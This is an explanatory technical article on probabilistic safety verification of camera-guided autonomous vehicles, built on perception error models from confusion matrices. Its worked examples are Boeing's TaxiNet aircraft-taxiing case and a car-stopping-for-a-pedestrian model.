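# Stochastic models of vision-network error in closed-loop safety verification

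## Why the vision network is replaced by a model of its errors

Closed-loop safety verification determines whether a machine under automatic control will stay out of a set of forbidden states, such as "off the taxiway" or "in contact with the car ahead". "Closed-loop" means that the analysis covers the whole repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and moving. This matters because a sensing error changes where the machine goes, and therefore what it senses next. Engineers have good methods for verifying machines that sense a few numbers, such as speed and distance. Machines that steer by camera are much harder to verify, because the controller relies on a neural network to turn each image into an estimate of the vehicle's position.

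A stochastic model of vision-network error avoids that obstacle. The analyst replaces the camera and the network with a table that gives, for each true position, the probability that the network outputs each possible estimate. The resulting model is small enough for a computer to calculate the probability that the whole system fails.

### The control loop

The standard example is an aircraft keeping to the centre line of a taxiway. Boeing built an experimental system for this task around a network called TaxiNet, and *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal et al., 2023) made it the main case study for the method. A camera on the aircraft photographs the ground ahead. TaxiNet uses the photograph to estimate the cross-track error, which is the distance in metres from the centre line, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction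 and the line. A controller turns these estimates into a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write such a loop as four functions:

| Part | Function | What the analyst has |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera | o = g(s, e) | no equation |
| Vision network | ŝ = h(o) | a program to run, treated as a black box |
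| Controller | u = π(ŝ) | an equation or a list of rules |
| Dynamics | s′ = f(s, u) | an equation or a list of rules |

Here s is the true state, e is everything else in the surroundings that affects the image o, ŝ is the estimated state, u is the steering command, and s′ is the true state one control step later.

The known half is short. For a scaled-down version of the taxiing problem, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, give all of it in three lines, with p for cross-track position, θ for heading error and φ for steering angle:

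p′ = p + vδ sin θ

θ′ = θ + (v/L) δ tan φ

φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

The speed v is 5 metres per second, the wheelbase L is 5 metres and the time step δ is 0.05 seconds. The camera affects the calculation only through the two estimates p̂ and θ̂. Given those estimates, the rest of the calculation is simple trigonometry.

There is also direct evidence that the unknown half causes the failures. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) ran an early TaxiNet more than 4,000 times in a flight simulator, with random starting positions, times of day and weather. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centre line in ten seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When the team repeated the failing cases with the controller given the true position instead of the network's estimate,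 all of them passed.

### Why direct verification stalls

The most direct approach is to treat the network as a mathematical function and prove that its estimate is accurate enough for every image the camera could produce. Neural network verifiers are software for this kind of proof. Given a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, a verifier tries either to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set or to find an input that violates it.

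Vision networks are hard to verify partly because of their size. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the problems that current verifiers attempt. The largest network is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, so big networks are not wholly out of reach. But the competition's two image classifiers built purely as vision transformers, a more recent design, have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their proposers cut down the layers because transformers are hard to verify, and these networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

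The more fundamental difficulty is defining the set of inputs. Most image problems in the competition start from a given picture and allow a small disturbance of it. For the vision transformers, each pixel value may shift by up to 1/255. Solving such a problem shows whether a little noise could change the network's output on that one picture. The taxiing problem instead needs the set of all photographs that the camera could take from two metres left of the centre line. No formula describes that set. Photographs from the same spot at dawn and at noon can differ by far more than 1/255 in almost every pixel, and a proof about one does not cover the other.

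Researchers have partly succeeded in supplying the missing formula from states to camera images. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) can bound the colour of every pixel over a continuous range of camera positions, provided that the scene has already been modelled as a cloud of coloured, translucent blobs. Akinwande and colleagues replace the camera with a second neural network, which generates images from states, and verify the loop with this generator in it. The resulting guarantee covers the images that the generator can produce, and they state that no formal guarantee ties the generator to the real camera. On an emergency-braking problem with grey images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 numbers each, the verification took 1,043 hours of computing on a graphics processor. The TaxiNet that Păsăreanu and colleagues studied takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers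 each.

### One position, many images

The true state in the taxiing problem consists of two numbers, so nearly all of the variation in those 216,000 must come from other things, such as the time of day, the clouds and the distance already travelled along the taxiway. Fremont and colleagues found an example by accident. Their TaxiNet did badly between two and three in the afternoon under a clear sky, although the picture was bright and the markings were easy to see. The cause was the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the frame shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When they kept the aircraft in a fixed position and varied only the time of day, performance fluctuated strongly through the afternoon. The fluctuations disappeared when they switched off shadows in the simulator.

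Nothing in the network is random here. The same image always produces the same two numbers. But a person who knows only the aircraft's true position cannot predict those numbers, because the position does not fix the image. The most that the position can fix is a probability distribution over estimates:

α(s)(ŝ) = the probability, over random surroundings e, that h(g(s, e)) = ŝ

This map α is the perception error model. It covers the camera and network together, and all of its randomness comes from e. It therefore depends on more than the network: if it rains more often, α changes even if the network stays the same.

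α is attractive because an analyst can estimate it without looking inside either black box. Păsăreanu and colleagues run the network on photographs whose true positions are known and tabulate its answers. The size of the table depends on how many states the analyst distinguishes, not on how many parameters the network has.

### From error model to Markov chain

Once α stands in for camera and network, images drop out of the loop. From the true state s, draw an estimate ŝ with probability α(s)(ŝ), then apply the controller and the dynamics. Several estimates may lead to the same next state, so their probabilities add up:

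P(s, s′) = the sum of α(s)(ŝ) over all ŝ for which f(s, π(ŝ)) = s′

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) uses essentially this construction. It needs a finite list of states, so the analyst divides the continuous range of positions into bins and treats each bin as one state. The controller and dynamics then become lookup rules. In the published code of Păsăreanu and colleagues, one rule turns the aircraft left if the estimate is "centred, pointing right". Under another rule, an aircraft that is actually at the far left and pointing straight ahead leaves the taxiway if it turns left. An aircraft in that state therefore leaves the taxiway if the network wrongly estimates "centred, pointing right", and α gives the probability of that estimate.

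The result is a Markov chain, which is a finite set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there. A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds choices. Each state offers one or more actions, and each action has its own probability distribution over next states, so a Markov chain is an MDP with only one action in each state. The actions in a model of a game are the player's moves, but in a safety analysis they can represent conditions that nobody can assign a probability to, such as whether the next stretch of taxiway is in sun or shade. The analyst then assumes the worst choice each time.

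The quantity of interest is the probability of reaching an error state within k steps. Write x_k(s) for that probability starting from s. For an error state it is 1 whatever k is. For every other state x_0(s) = 0, and

x_k(s) = the sum over all s′ of P(s, s′) · x_{k−1}(s′)

In words: take one step, then ask for the probability of failing in the steps that are left.

A three-state example with invented numbers shows the whole calculation. The aircraft is at the centre of the taxiway, near the edge, or off the taxiway. At the centre, the estimate is right with probability 0.9 and the aircraft stays there; otherwise the controller steers it near the edge. Near the edge, the estimate is right with probability 0.8 and the aircraft returns to the centre; otherwise it leaves the taxiway and does not return.

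| Steps k | Failure probability from centre | Failure probability from edge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.038 | 0.216 |
| 4 | 0.0558 | 0.2304 |

The entry for three steps from the centre is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.038. Listing the paths gives the same total, since the aircraft can go to the edge and then straight off (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02), or stay at the centre for one step first (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.018). Raising the matrix of transition probabilities to the third power also gives 0.038, in the centre row and the "off" column. Watson and colleagues compute failure probabilities by raising a matrix of transition probabilities to a power in the same way. This works because the aircraft cannot leave the error state, so the probability of being there after k steps equals the probability of having reached it within k steps.

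For an MDP, the recursion takes the largest sum among the available actions. If the chance of a wrong estimate at the centre is 0.1 in bright light and 0.2 in the dark, and the lighting is not known in advance, the worst-case figure for three steps is 0.072 instead of 0.038.

A failure probability means little without its horizon, the number of steps k. In the bright-light version of the example, the probability of failure from the centre is about 0.16 after ten steps and 0.84 after a hundred. With no limit on the number of steps, it is exactly 1, as it is for any finite chain in which failure can be reached from every state. The time that k steps take depends on how often the controller acts. A hundred steps last a hundred seconds if it acts once a second, as in the taxiing benchmark, and five seconds if it acts twenty times a second, as in the emergency-braking benchmark.

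### Putting the question to a model checker

Probabilistic model checking is the automated version of this calculation. The user supplies a Markov chain or an MDP, together with a property in a formal language, and the program computes the probability that the model satisfies the property. The usual language for such models is PCTL, short for probabilistic computation tree logic. In it, the question from the example reads

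`P=? [ F<=3 "off" ]`

where F means "at some point in the future" and `<=3` sets the horizon. The user can also state a requirement and get a yes or no. `P<0.05 [ F<=3 "off" ]` is true at the centre, since 0.038 is below 0.05. With a horizon of four steps it is false.

For the taxiing study, Boeing specified two conditions for safe operation, which Păsăreanu and colleagues turned into queries of this kind. One computes the probability that the aircraft ever gets more than 8 metres from the centre line, and the other computes the probability that its heading error ever exceeds 35 degrees. Neither query contains a step bound. Instead, the model sets the horizon with a counter that stops after a set number of control cycles. According to PRISM's manual page on such queries, *The P operator*, a step bound counts transitions of the model. The taxiing code uses five transitions for each control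 cycle, so a bound of 30 in the query would cover six cycles.

PRISM and the newer Storm are the two programs that recur in this literature. Storm is open source and can also read models in PRISM's language. Both are fast on problems of this size. On a laptop, PRISM took less than a tenth of a second to evaluate a taxiing query with a horizon of 30.

### Exact arithmetic on uncertain numbers

Once the network is replaced, the difficulty is getting the model's probabilities right. A model checker solves the model's equations to a tolerance that the user sets, so its arithmetic is exact for practical purposes. But it cannot check whether the probabilities match any real aircraft, and its answer is correct only for the model it is given. In the small example, the chance of a wrong estimate is 0.1 at the centre and 0.2 at the edge, which gives a failure probability of 0.038 over three steps from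 the centre. If the chance at the edge is really 0.3, the failure probability is 0.057. If the chance at the centre is also really 0.2, it is 0.108.

An example from outside aviation shows how large the effect can be. In the Storm tutorial *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) analyse a children's board game in which the players must gather all the fruit before a raven arrives. With a fair die and the best play, the players win with probability 0.6314. If the probability of each face can instead lie anywhere within 1/36 of 1/6, the model becomes an interval MDP, whose probabilities are known only to within a range. The winning probability under best play can then be anything from 0.4315 to 0.7961. Volk and colleagues remark that this small change to the die matters much more than how the players play.

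The probabilities in α are estimated from a finite set of photographs taken at particular places on particular days. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes that the distribution of images stays fixed over time and that the test photographs are independent samples from that distribution. An afternoon shadow that stays in view over many frames makes both assumptions doubtful. To judge a failure probability computed this way, readers therefore need to know how α was obtained and how far the true error rates could be from it before the safety conclusion changed.

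## Building the error model from a confusion matrix: aircraft taxiing

In 2023 Păsăreanu and colleagues obtained α for TaxiNet by counting the network's answers on labelled photographs and turning the counts into fractions. They published the counts and the code for the resulting Markov chain, so a reader can follow the calculation by hand from the photographs to a failure probability. Some of the same researchers had already used such a map to design controllers in 2022, and Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray had used classification metrics to analyse a whole system in 2021.

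### The network and the photographs

Boeing developed TaxiNet for Assured Autonomy, a project of the American military research agency DARPA. In the version that Fremont and colleagues tested, the camera sits on the right wing and faces forward. The network in the 2023 study has 24 layers. Five are convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns in the image. Three are dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 units, in which every unit takes input from all of the previous layer. The output layer then gives the two estimates.

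On 11,108 images that Boeing supplied with their true positions, the cross-track estimate was wrong by 1.185 metres on average and the heading estimate by 7.86 degrees. The safety limits are 8 metres and 35 degrees, and the 8-metre limit is much looser than the 1.5 metres Boeing required of the earlier version. Scaling the network's outputs keeps both estimates within these limits, so TaxiNet can never output a position off the taxiway, but this does not prevent the aircraft from leaving it.

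### Five positions and three headings

The controller in the study handles only a small number of discrete cases, so the team sorted the network's continuous outputs into bins. Negative values are to the left.

| Position | Cross-track error (m) | Heading | Heading error (degrees) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Far left | −8.0 to −4.8 | Pointing left | −35 to −11.67 |
| Left | −4.8 to −1.6 | Straight | −11.67 to 11.66 |
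| Centre | −1.6 to 1.6 | Pointing right | 11.66 to 35 |
| Right | 1.6 to 4.8 | | |
| Far right | 4.8 to 8.0 | | |

Five positions and three headings make 15 possible true states, besides the two kinds of failure. An estimate counts as correct if it falls in the same bin as the true position, whatever its error in metres. If the aircraft is 1.5 metres left of the line and the network puts it 1.5 metres right, the estimate is correct because both values fall in the centre bin. If the network puts it 1.7 metres left, the estimate is wrong because it falls outside that bin.

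By this measure TaxiNet gets the position right on 62.4% of the images and the heading right on 70.0%. These figures are close to what its average errors imply. If the true positions are spread evenly across a bin 3.2 metres wide, the average error of 1.185 metres puts the estimate in the wrong bin about 1.185/3.2 = 37% of the time, and the actual share of wrong positions is 37.6%. The same calculation for heading, with bins about 23.3 degrees wide, gives 34%, compared with an actual 30.0%.

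### From counts to probabilities

A confusion matrix has one row for each true class and one column for each answer. These are the counts for heading:

| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right | Images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pointing left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Pointing right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

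Let C(s, ŝ) be the number of images with true class s that the network puts in class ŝ. The estimate of the error model is

α(s)(ŝ) = C(s, ŝ) / (the sum of C(s, y) over all classes y)

Each probability is a count divided by the total of its row. For an aircraft heading straight, the estimate is "straight" with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675, "left" with probability 2,139/7,035 = 0.304, and "right" with probability 148/7,035 = 0.021.

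Dividing by the row total matters because Boeing's images do not cover the states evenly. More than three times as many images show a straight heading as show either of the other headings. The overall accuracy of 70.0% depends on this mixture and would be lower if more of the images showed an aircraft pointing right. Each row of α is computed from images of only one true class, so adding images of other classes does not change it.

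The network classifies the heading correctly in 95.7% of images where the aircraft points left, but in only 51.6% where it points right. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain the difference. The network also answers "left" for 4,360 images, although only 2,010 show an aircraft pointing left. Part of its high accuracy on left headings therefore comes from a general tendency to answer "left", which also produces most of the danger in the calculation below.

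The counts for position, with the fractions in brackets, are as follows:

| True position | Est. far left | Est. left | Est. centre | Est. right | Est. far right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Far left | 101 (0.254) | 145 (0.364) | 152 (0.382) | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 11 (0.004) | 992 (0.368) | 1,686 (0.627) | 4 (0.001) | 0 |
| Centre | 0 | 40 (0.010) | 3,440 (0.842) | 604 (0.148) | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 4 (0.001) | 1,119 (0.339) | 2,173 (0.658) | 8 (0.002) |
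| Far right | 0 | 0 | 151 (0.240) | 254 (0.404) | 224 (0.356) |

The network is most accurate at the centre, which the team attributes to training mainly on runs that followed the line. When the aircraft is in the left bin, the network outputs "centre" more often than "left". The team's table also shows that the network mistook one side of the line for the other in eight of 11,108 images, four from each side, although the team writes that it makes no such "blatant" errors. These errors enter the Markov chain as transitions with probability 0.001. Any error with a count of zero is assigned a probability of zero, so it cannot occur in the chain.

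### Adding the controller and the dynamics

The controller can go straight, turn left or turn right. It treats "left" and "far left" the same, and "right" and "far right" the same, so its rules fit in a small table.

| Estimated position | Estimated pointing left | Estimated straight | Estimated pointing right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left or far left | turn right | turn right | go straight |
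| Centre | turn right | go straight | turn left |
| Right or far right | go straight | turn left | turn left |

The rules for the aircraft's movement, which the published code lists case by case, come down to these:

- If the command is "go straight", an aircraft with a straight heading stays in its bin. One that points left or right moves one bin in that direction and keeps its heading.
- If an aircraft with a straight heading turns, it moves one bin to that side and now points that way.
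- If an aircraft turns against its heading, it straightens out and stays in its bin.
- If an aircraft turns further in the direction it already points, it breaks the 35-degree limit.
- If a move would carry the aircraft beyond the outermost bin, it leaves the taxiway.

These rules are safe when the estimates are correct. An aircraft at the centre with a straight heading stays there. An aircraft that is right of centre and pointing right turns left twice and then right once, which brings it back to the centre line. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) confirmed this for a similar model with three positions instead of five in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They gave the controller the true state at every step, and an exhaustive search found no path to an error. Any failure in such a model therefore requires at least one wrong estimate.

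Composition now follows the formula for P(s, s′) from the previous section, with the controller's table as π and the movement rules as f. The remaining problem is that the team has one confusion matrix for position and another for heading, while the controller needs a pair. The code draws the two estimates independently, so the probability of a pair is a product:

α(position, heading)(estimated position, estimated heading) = α_position(position)(estimated position) × α_heading(heading)(estimated heading)

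### The first two control steps

The aircraft starts at the centre with a straight heading. The three position estimates have probabilities 0.010, 0.842 and 0.148, and the three heading estimates have probabilities 0.304, 0.675 and 0.021. Multiplying them gives the probability of each of the nine position-heading pairs, and each pair leads to a command.

| | Est. pointing left (0.304) | Est. straight (0.675) | Est. pointing right (0.021) |
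| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Est. left (0.010) | 0.0030, turn right | 0.0068, turn right | 0.0002, go straight |
| Est. centre (0.842) | 0.2560, turn right | 0.5684, go straight | 0.0177, turn left |
| Est. right (0.148) | 0.0450, go straight | 0.0999, turn left | 0.0031, turn left |

Adding up the cells with the same command gives 0.614 for going straight, 0.266 for turning right and 0.121 for turning left (the total is 1.001 because of rounding). Both turns are mistakes, since the aircraft was where it should be. Nearly all the right turns come from one cell, where the network identifies the position correctly but gives the heading as "left".

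Some of the commands to go straight also rest on wrong estimates. With probability 0.045, the network gets both position and heading wrong, estimating that the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing left. An aircraft in that state would already be returning to the line, so the controller commands it to go straight, which is still the correct command for the aircraft's true state.

After one step the aircraft is in one of three states:

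- at the centre with a straight heading, with probability 0.614;
- in the right bin and pointing right, with probability 0.266;
- in the left bin and pointing left, with probability 0.121.

No failure has occurred yet. In the second step, the aircraft breaks the heading limit if it repeats the turn it has just made.

When the aircraft is in the right bin and pointing right, the controller turns it right again if the estimate is "centre, pointing left", which has probability 0.339 × 0.107 = 0.0363. The estimates "left, straight" and "left, pointing left" also cause a right turn, but together they add only 0.0005, and their probabilities are nonzero only because the network misclassified right as left in four images. The total probability of turning right again is 0.0368.

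For the aircraft in the left bin, pointing left, the corresponding figure is 0.00004. It would turn left a second time only if the network estimated its heading as "pointing right", or placed it on the wrong side of the line and estimated its heading as "straight". The network never estimated "right" for any of the 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left, so only the second combination can cause the turn in the error model.

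The probability that the aircraft breaks the heading limit within two steps is therefore

0.266 × 0.0368 + 0.121 × 0.00004 ≈ 0.0098

About 95% of this comes from one sequence of events. The aircraft is on the line and heading straight, but the network classifies its heading as "left", so the controller turns it right. The aircraft is now right of the line and pointing right, but the network classifies it as centred and pointing left, so the controller turns it right again. Sequences that end with the aircraft pointing too far left are almost two thousand times less likely.

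The aircraft needs at least three steps to leave the taxiway. The most likely route begins with the same mistaken right turn. Because the aircraft still points right, two commands to go straight then carry it into the far-right bin and over the edge. The probability of leaving by this route or a much rarer one on the left is 0.0091.

### Longer horizons

The team used PRISM to compute both failure probabilities over a range of horizons, always from the centre line with a straight heading. The code counts steps from 1 and allows a move only while the counter is below the horizon, so the horizon of 30 mentioned earlier covers 29 moves. Continuing the hand calculation with the published probabilities gives the following values:

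| Moves | Leaves the taxiway | Breaks the heading limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 0.079 | 0.096 |
| 29 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The chain stops at the first failure of either kind, so the two columns can be added. The probability that the aircraft has failed after 29 moves is about 0.47. From about the eighth move onward, an aircraft that has not yet failed has a steady chance of around 2.3% of failing at the next move.

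Such an aircraft would be unacceptable, but nobody was proposing to use it in this state. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a short horizon is enough because the controller only has to steer between two waypoints set by a separate planning layer. They also report that Boeing cared more about the trends than the exact probabilities because the system was at an early stage. Boeing began retraining the network based on the confusion matrices. The team then computed confidence intervals for the failure probabilities and analysed a version with a run-time guard, which rejects some images before the controller uses them.

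### The size of the model

The two tables contain 25 and 9 probabilities, or 34 in all. A larger network or a sharper camera would not change that number, because each image would still add one count to one cell of each table.

Using more bins makes the model larger. When *Assumption Generation* increased the number of position bins from 3 to 101 and kept the same three headings, the model of the controller and dynamics alone grew from 99 states to 92,709. More bins also spread the same images over more rows of the confusion matrix, leaving fewer images in each. The far-left bin already has only 398 images, compared with 4,084 for the centre.

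### Position and heading as separate draws

The team drew the two estimates separately to keep the Markov chain simple, and noted that a confusion matrix for the pair would be more precise. That matrix would have 15 rows and 15 columns, or 225 cells, with fewer images in each row. For example, the 398 far-left images would be divided among three headings.

Drawing the heading and position estimates separately requires two assumptions. The first is that errors in heading do not depend on the aircraft's true position, and errors in position do not depend on its true heading. The second is that, for a given true state, an error in one estimate does not make an error in the other more or less likely. Both assumptions are doubtful because the same network produces both estimates from the same photograph.

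Watson and colleagues published counts in 2025 that make it possible to check this. They divided Boeing's images into bright and dark groups and tabulated part of the results by pair of true and estimated positions. The two groups together contain 3,440 images with both positions at the centre, the same number as in the original table, so the data are evidently the same.

The independence assumption is accurate for an aircraft at the centre with a straight heading. When the network gets the position right, it estimates the heading as "left" 30.6% of the time, close to the model's 30.4%. The assumption is far less accurate when the aircraft is in the left bin with a straight heading. The network put 1,056 of these images at the centre and also estimated the heading as "left" for 804 of them, or 76%, compared with 30.4% in the model.

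When the network misjudges the aircraft's position or heading, it tends to get the other wrong in a matching way, probably because the two kinds of deviation look similar in the picture. If the aircraft is left of the line and heading straight, the line appears on the right. If it is on the line and pointing left, the line ahead also runs off to the right. The network has to tell the two cases apart from finer details.

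The controller turns right in both cases, so the paired error is harmless. If the errors are treated as independent, an aircraft in the left bin that the network wrongly puts at the centre gets the command to go straight 67.5% of the time and stays off the line. In the data, it would get that command 23% of the time.

The independence assumption is also pessimistic about another dangerous combination of estimates. An aircraft at the centre and pointing right breaks the heading limit if the network estimates its position correctly but its heading as "left". The model assumes that the heading estimate is "left" in 10.7% of such cases, but in the data it was "left" in 24 out of 557, or 4.3%.

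These examples, and a comparison over a longer horizon, suggest that the independent model overstates the risk. Watson and colleagues adapted the same PRISM model but used the counts for pairs. With bright and dark images mixed at random, they obtained a failure probability of 0.307 over 40 steps, even though they allowed a one-in-ten chance of starting in the worst state. The independent chain gives nearly 0.6 from the best starting state. The two models may differ in other details, so independence may not explain the whole gap. With a different network or controller, the independent model could instead understate the risk, because matching errors could make a bad command more likely.

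### Invented dynamics and representative images

The probabilities in α come from a real network, but the team wrote the movement rules for the study as a simple discrete model, not from a real aircraft. The rules specify neither a speed nor the length of a time step, so "29 moves" can't be converted to seconds. They are also crude near the bin boundaries. An aircraft that points 12 degrees to the right and turns right once more counts as having exceeded 35 degrees, which would require a turn of more than 23 degrees in one step. The team planned to use finer bins and validate the model in simulation.

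The team also assumes that the test images are independent samples from a fixed distribution. An earlier study, *Case Study*, casts some doubt on their independence. In it, Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues examined a Boeing network with the same layers and image size. They write that the training and test images for such networks typically come from the flight simulator X-Plane, which produces them at regular intervals as the aircraft moves.

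The two studies probably used the same stock of images, since each had 16,662 in total. Kadron and colleagues had sets of 13,885 and 2,777, while the 2023 team had 11,108 and another 5,554 that it set aside to develop the guard. If they did use the same stock, many of the photographs behind the confusion matrix are neighbouring frames from the same run, and each adds less information than an independent photograph would.

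Wrong estimates also come in runs. Kadron and colleagues looked for activation patterns in the network that accompanied heading errors of more than 5 degrees. The most common pattern covered 558 images, which formed 30 unbroken sequences, the longest with 65 images. The Markov chain doesn't model these runs, because it draws a new estimate at every step without regard to the last one. The two-step figure of 0.0098 is the probability of one wrong "left" multiplied by the probability of another. If whatever caused the first is still in view in the next image, the second is probably more likely than the table implies.

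## Which perception errors matter to the whole system

In the taxiing model, some wrong estimates are harmless because they leave the steering command unchanged, while others cause the aircraft to leave the taxiway. Both kinds lower accuracy equally, so two networks with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how often the vehicle fails.

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray studied this gap in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021), using a simple model of a car approaching a pedestrian. In 2023 they changed how the confusion matrix counts errors, and Badithela then extended the work in a Caltech thesis.

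### A car that must stop for a pedestrian

The road is a row of 65 cells, and the place where a pedestrian may be waiting is beside cell 57. The car's state consists of its cell and its speed in cells per step. At each step the car moves forward by its current speed, and its speed can then change by at most one. Beside cell 57 there is a pedestrian, some other object or nothing, and this stays the same while the car approaches. At every step the classifier outputs one of these three labels, and the controller treats it as true:

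- If the label is "pedestrian", the car follows a plan for stopping exactly at cell 56.
- If the label is "object", the car slows by one unit per step until its speed is 1.
- If the label is "nothing", the car speeds up by one unit per step until it reaches its maximum speed.

The team wrote the requirement in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for properties of whole sequences of states. It has three parts, each of which must hold at every step:

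1. If there is a pedestrian, the car is either short of cell 56 or at rest in it.
2. If there is no pedestrian, the car is not at rest in cell 56.
3. The car is not at rest in any of cells 1 to 55.

Small changes to such formulas matter. The first part of the formula printed in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) restricts the car only while it is in cell 56, so a car that jumped from cell 55 to cell 57 in one step would satisfy that part. Because the paper's computed probabilities fall as speed rises, the calculation presumably used a stricter form.

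The team builds one Markov chain for each of the three true labels, combining the confusion matrix with the controller in the same way as in the taxiing model. With a maximum speed of 10, the car has 65 × 11 = 715 states. Write q(c, v) for the probability that a car in cell c at speed v meets the requirement when a pedestrian is waiting. Then

q(c, v) = the sum over labels y of C(y | pedestrian) · q(c′, v′)

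where C(y | pedestrian) is the probability that the classifier outputs y for a pedestrian, and (c′, v′) is the state that follows when the controller acts on y. The value is 1 if the car is at rest in cell 56, and 0 if it is moving in cell 56 or has passed it. The model checker Storm solves these equations, which give a satisfaction probability for every starting cell and speed.

### The same mistake at different moments

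For their first experiments, the team used an illustrative confusion matrix. When a pedestrian is waiting, the classifier outputs "pedestrian" with probability 10/15, "object" with probability 2/15 and "nothing" with probability 3/15.

Suppose the car starts in cell 1 at speed 10. If it slows at every step, it travels 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells and stops exactly in cell 56. It has no distance to spare, so it must slow at all ten steps. At the first nine, "object" is as good as "pedestrian", because both labels slow the car. At the tenth step the car is moving at speed 1, and only "pedestrian" will stop it. The probability that it stops for the pedestrian is therefore

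(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.0895

Mistaking the pedestrian for an object is harmless nine times and fatal the tenth. Mistaking the pedestrian for nothing is fatal at any step.

Detectors with equal accuracy can therefore give very different failure probabilities. The table compares the team's matrix with two invented ones. All three give a 2/3 probability of recognising a pedestrian and the same performance when there is no pedestrian, so their overall accuracy is the same.

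| Errors when a pedestrian is waiting | Stops for the pedestrian | Fails to stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All "object" | 2/3 = 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 2/15 "object", 3/15 "nothing" | 0.0895 | 0.910 |
| All "nothing" | (2/3)¹⁰ = 0.017 | 0.983 |

A higher detection rate does not guarantee a safer car either. If a detector recognises the pedestrian 95% of the time but outputs "nothing" in the other 5%, the car stops with probability 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60. The first detector in the table does better, although it recognises the pedestrian only 67% of the time. The comparison is extreme because the car has no spare braking distance. A car that starts slower or further back can recover from some of these errors.

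### Higher recall and unnecessary stops

Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector labels as pedestrians. Precision is the share of its "pedestrian" labels that are correct. Raising one usually lowers the other. Developers of safety-critical systems usually favour recall because they consider a missed pedestrian worse than a false alarm.

Badithela and colleagues tested this preference by building confusion matrices from chosen values of precision p and recall r. If there is no pedestrian, the probability of a false "pedestrian" label in their matrices is

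r(1/p − 1)/2

The results are easiest to calculate for a car whose maximum speed is 1. Such a car can stop in a single step, so only the label just before cell 56 matters. It stops for a pedestrian with probability r, and it stops without one with the probability of a false alarm. Three pairs of values show the trade-off:

| Recall | Precision | Stops when there is a pedestrian | Keeps going when there is none |
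| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.967 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.700 |

If a pedestrian is waiting on one approach in ten, the first detector meets the requirement on 93% of approaches and the third on only 72%. Raising recall from 0.60 to 0.90 makes the car break its requirement four times as often. The team's own plots, for a maximum speed of 5, also show that higher recall helps when a pedestrian is waiting and hurts when none is.

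This result depends on counting an unnecessary stop as a failure equal to driving past a pedestrian. On the same figures, the first detector drives past a waiting pedestrian on 4% of approaches and the third on 1%, so most people would choose the third. An unnecessary stop can be dangerous if another car is following closely, but the model contains no other cars. The experiment therefore shows that no single detector setting is best for every part of the requirement, not that high recall endangers pedestrians.

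At higher speeds, whether false alarms stop the car depends on how the controller responds to labels over many steps. In the first confusion matrix, the false-alarm probability is 2/15 if an object is beside the road and 3/15 if nothing is there. Yet a car starting in cell 1 at speed 10 stops wrongly with probability (13/15)⁹ × 2/15 = 0.037 if an object is present, and (5/15)⁹ × 3/15 = 0.00001 if nothing is there. When an object is present, the correct label "object" slows the car, and once it reaches speed 1, a single false alarm stops it. When nothing is there, the correct label keeps the car moving fast, so only an unbroken run of errors could stop it.

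### Separate tables for near and far objects

A single confusion matrix averages over all distances, but the car's last decisions depend on how well the detector works close up. In 2023, Badithela and colleagues therefore grouped objects by distance into 10-metre bands and made a confusion matrix for each band. The chain uses the matrix for the car's current distance from the crossing.

The test of this approach used YOLOv3, an object detector for camera images, and the first 85 scenes of nuScenes, a public collection of annotated driving recordings. The detector had been trained on a different dataset and did poorly. Within 10 metres it found 31 of 152 pedestrians, or 20%, and missed the other 121 entirely. At a maximum speed of 1, the computed probability of meeting the requirement was also around 20%, as expected when only the last label matters. At low speeds the probability was about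 twice that computed from a single matrix for all distances, because the single matrix applied the detector's poor long-range performance to the final metres.

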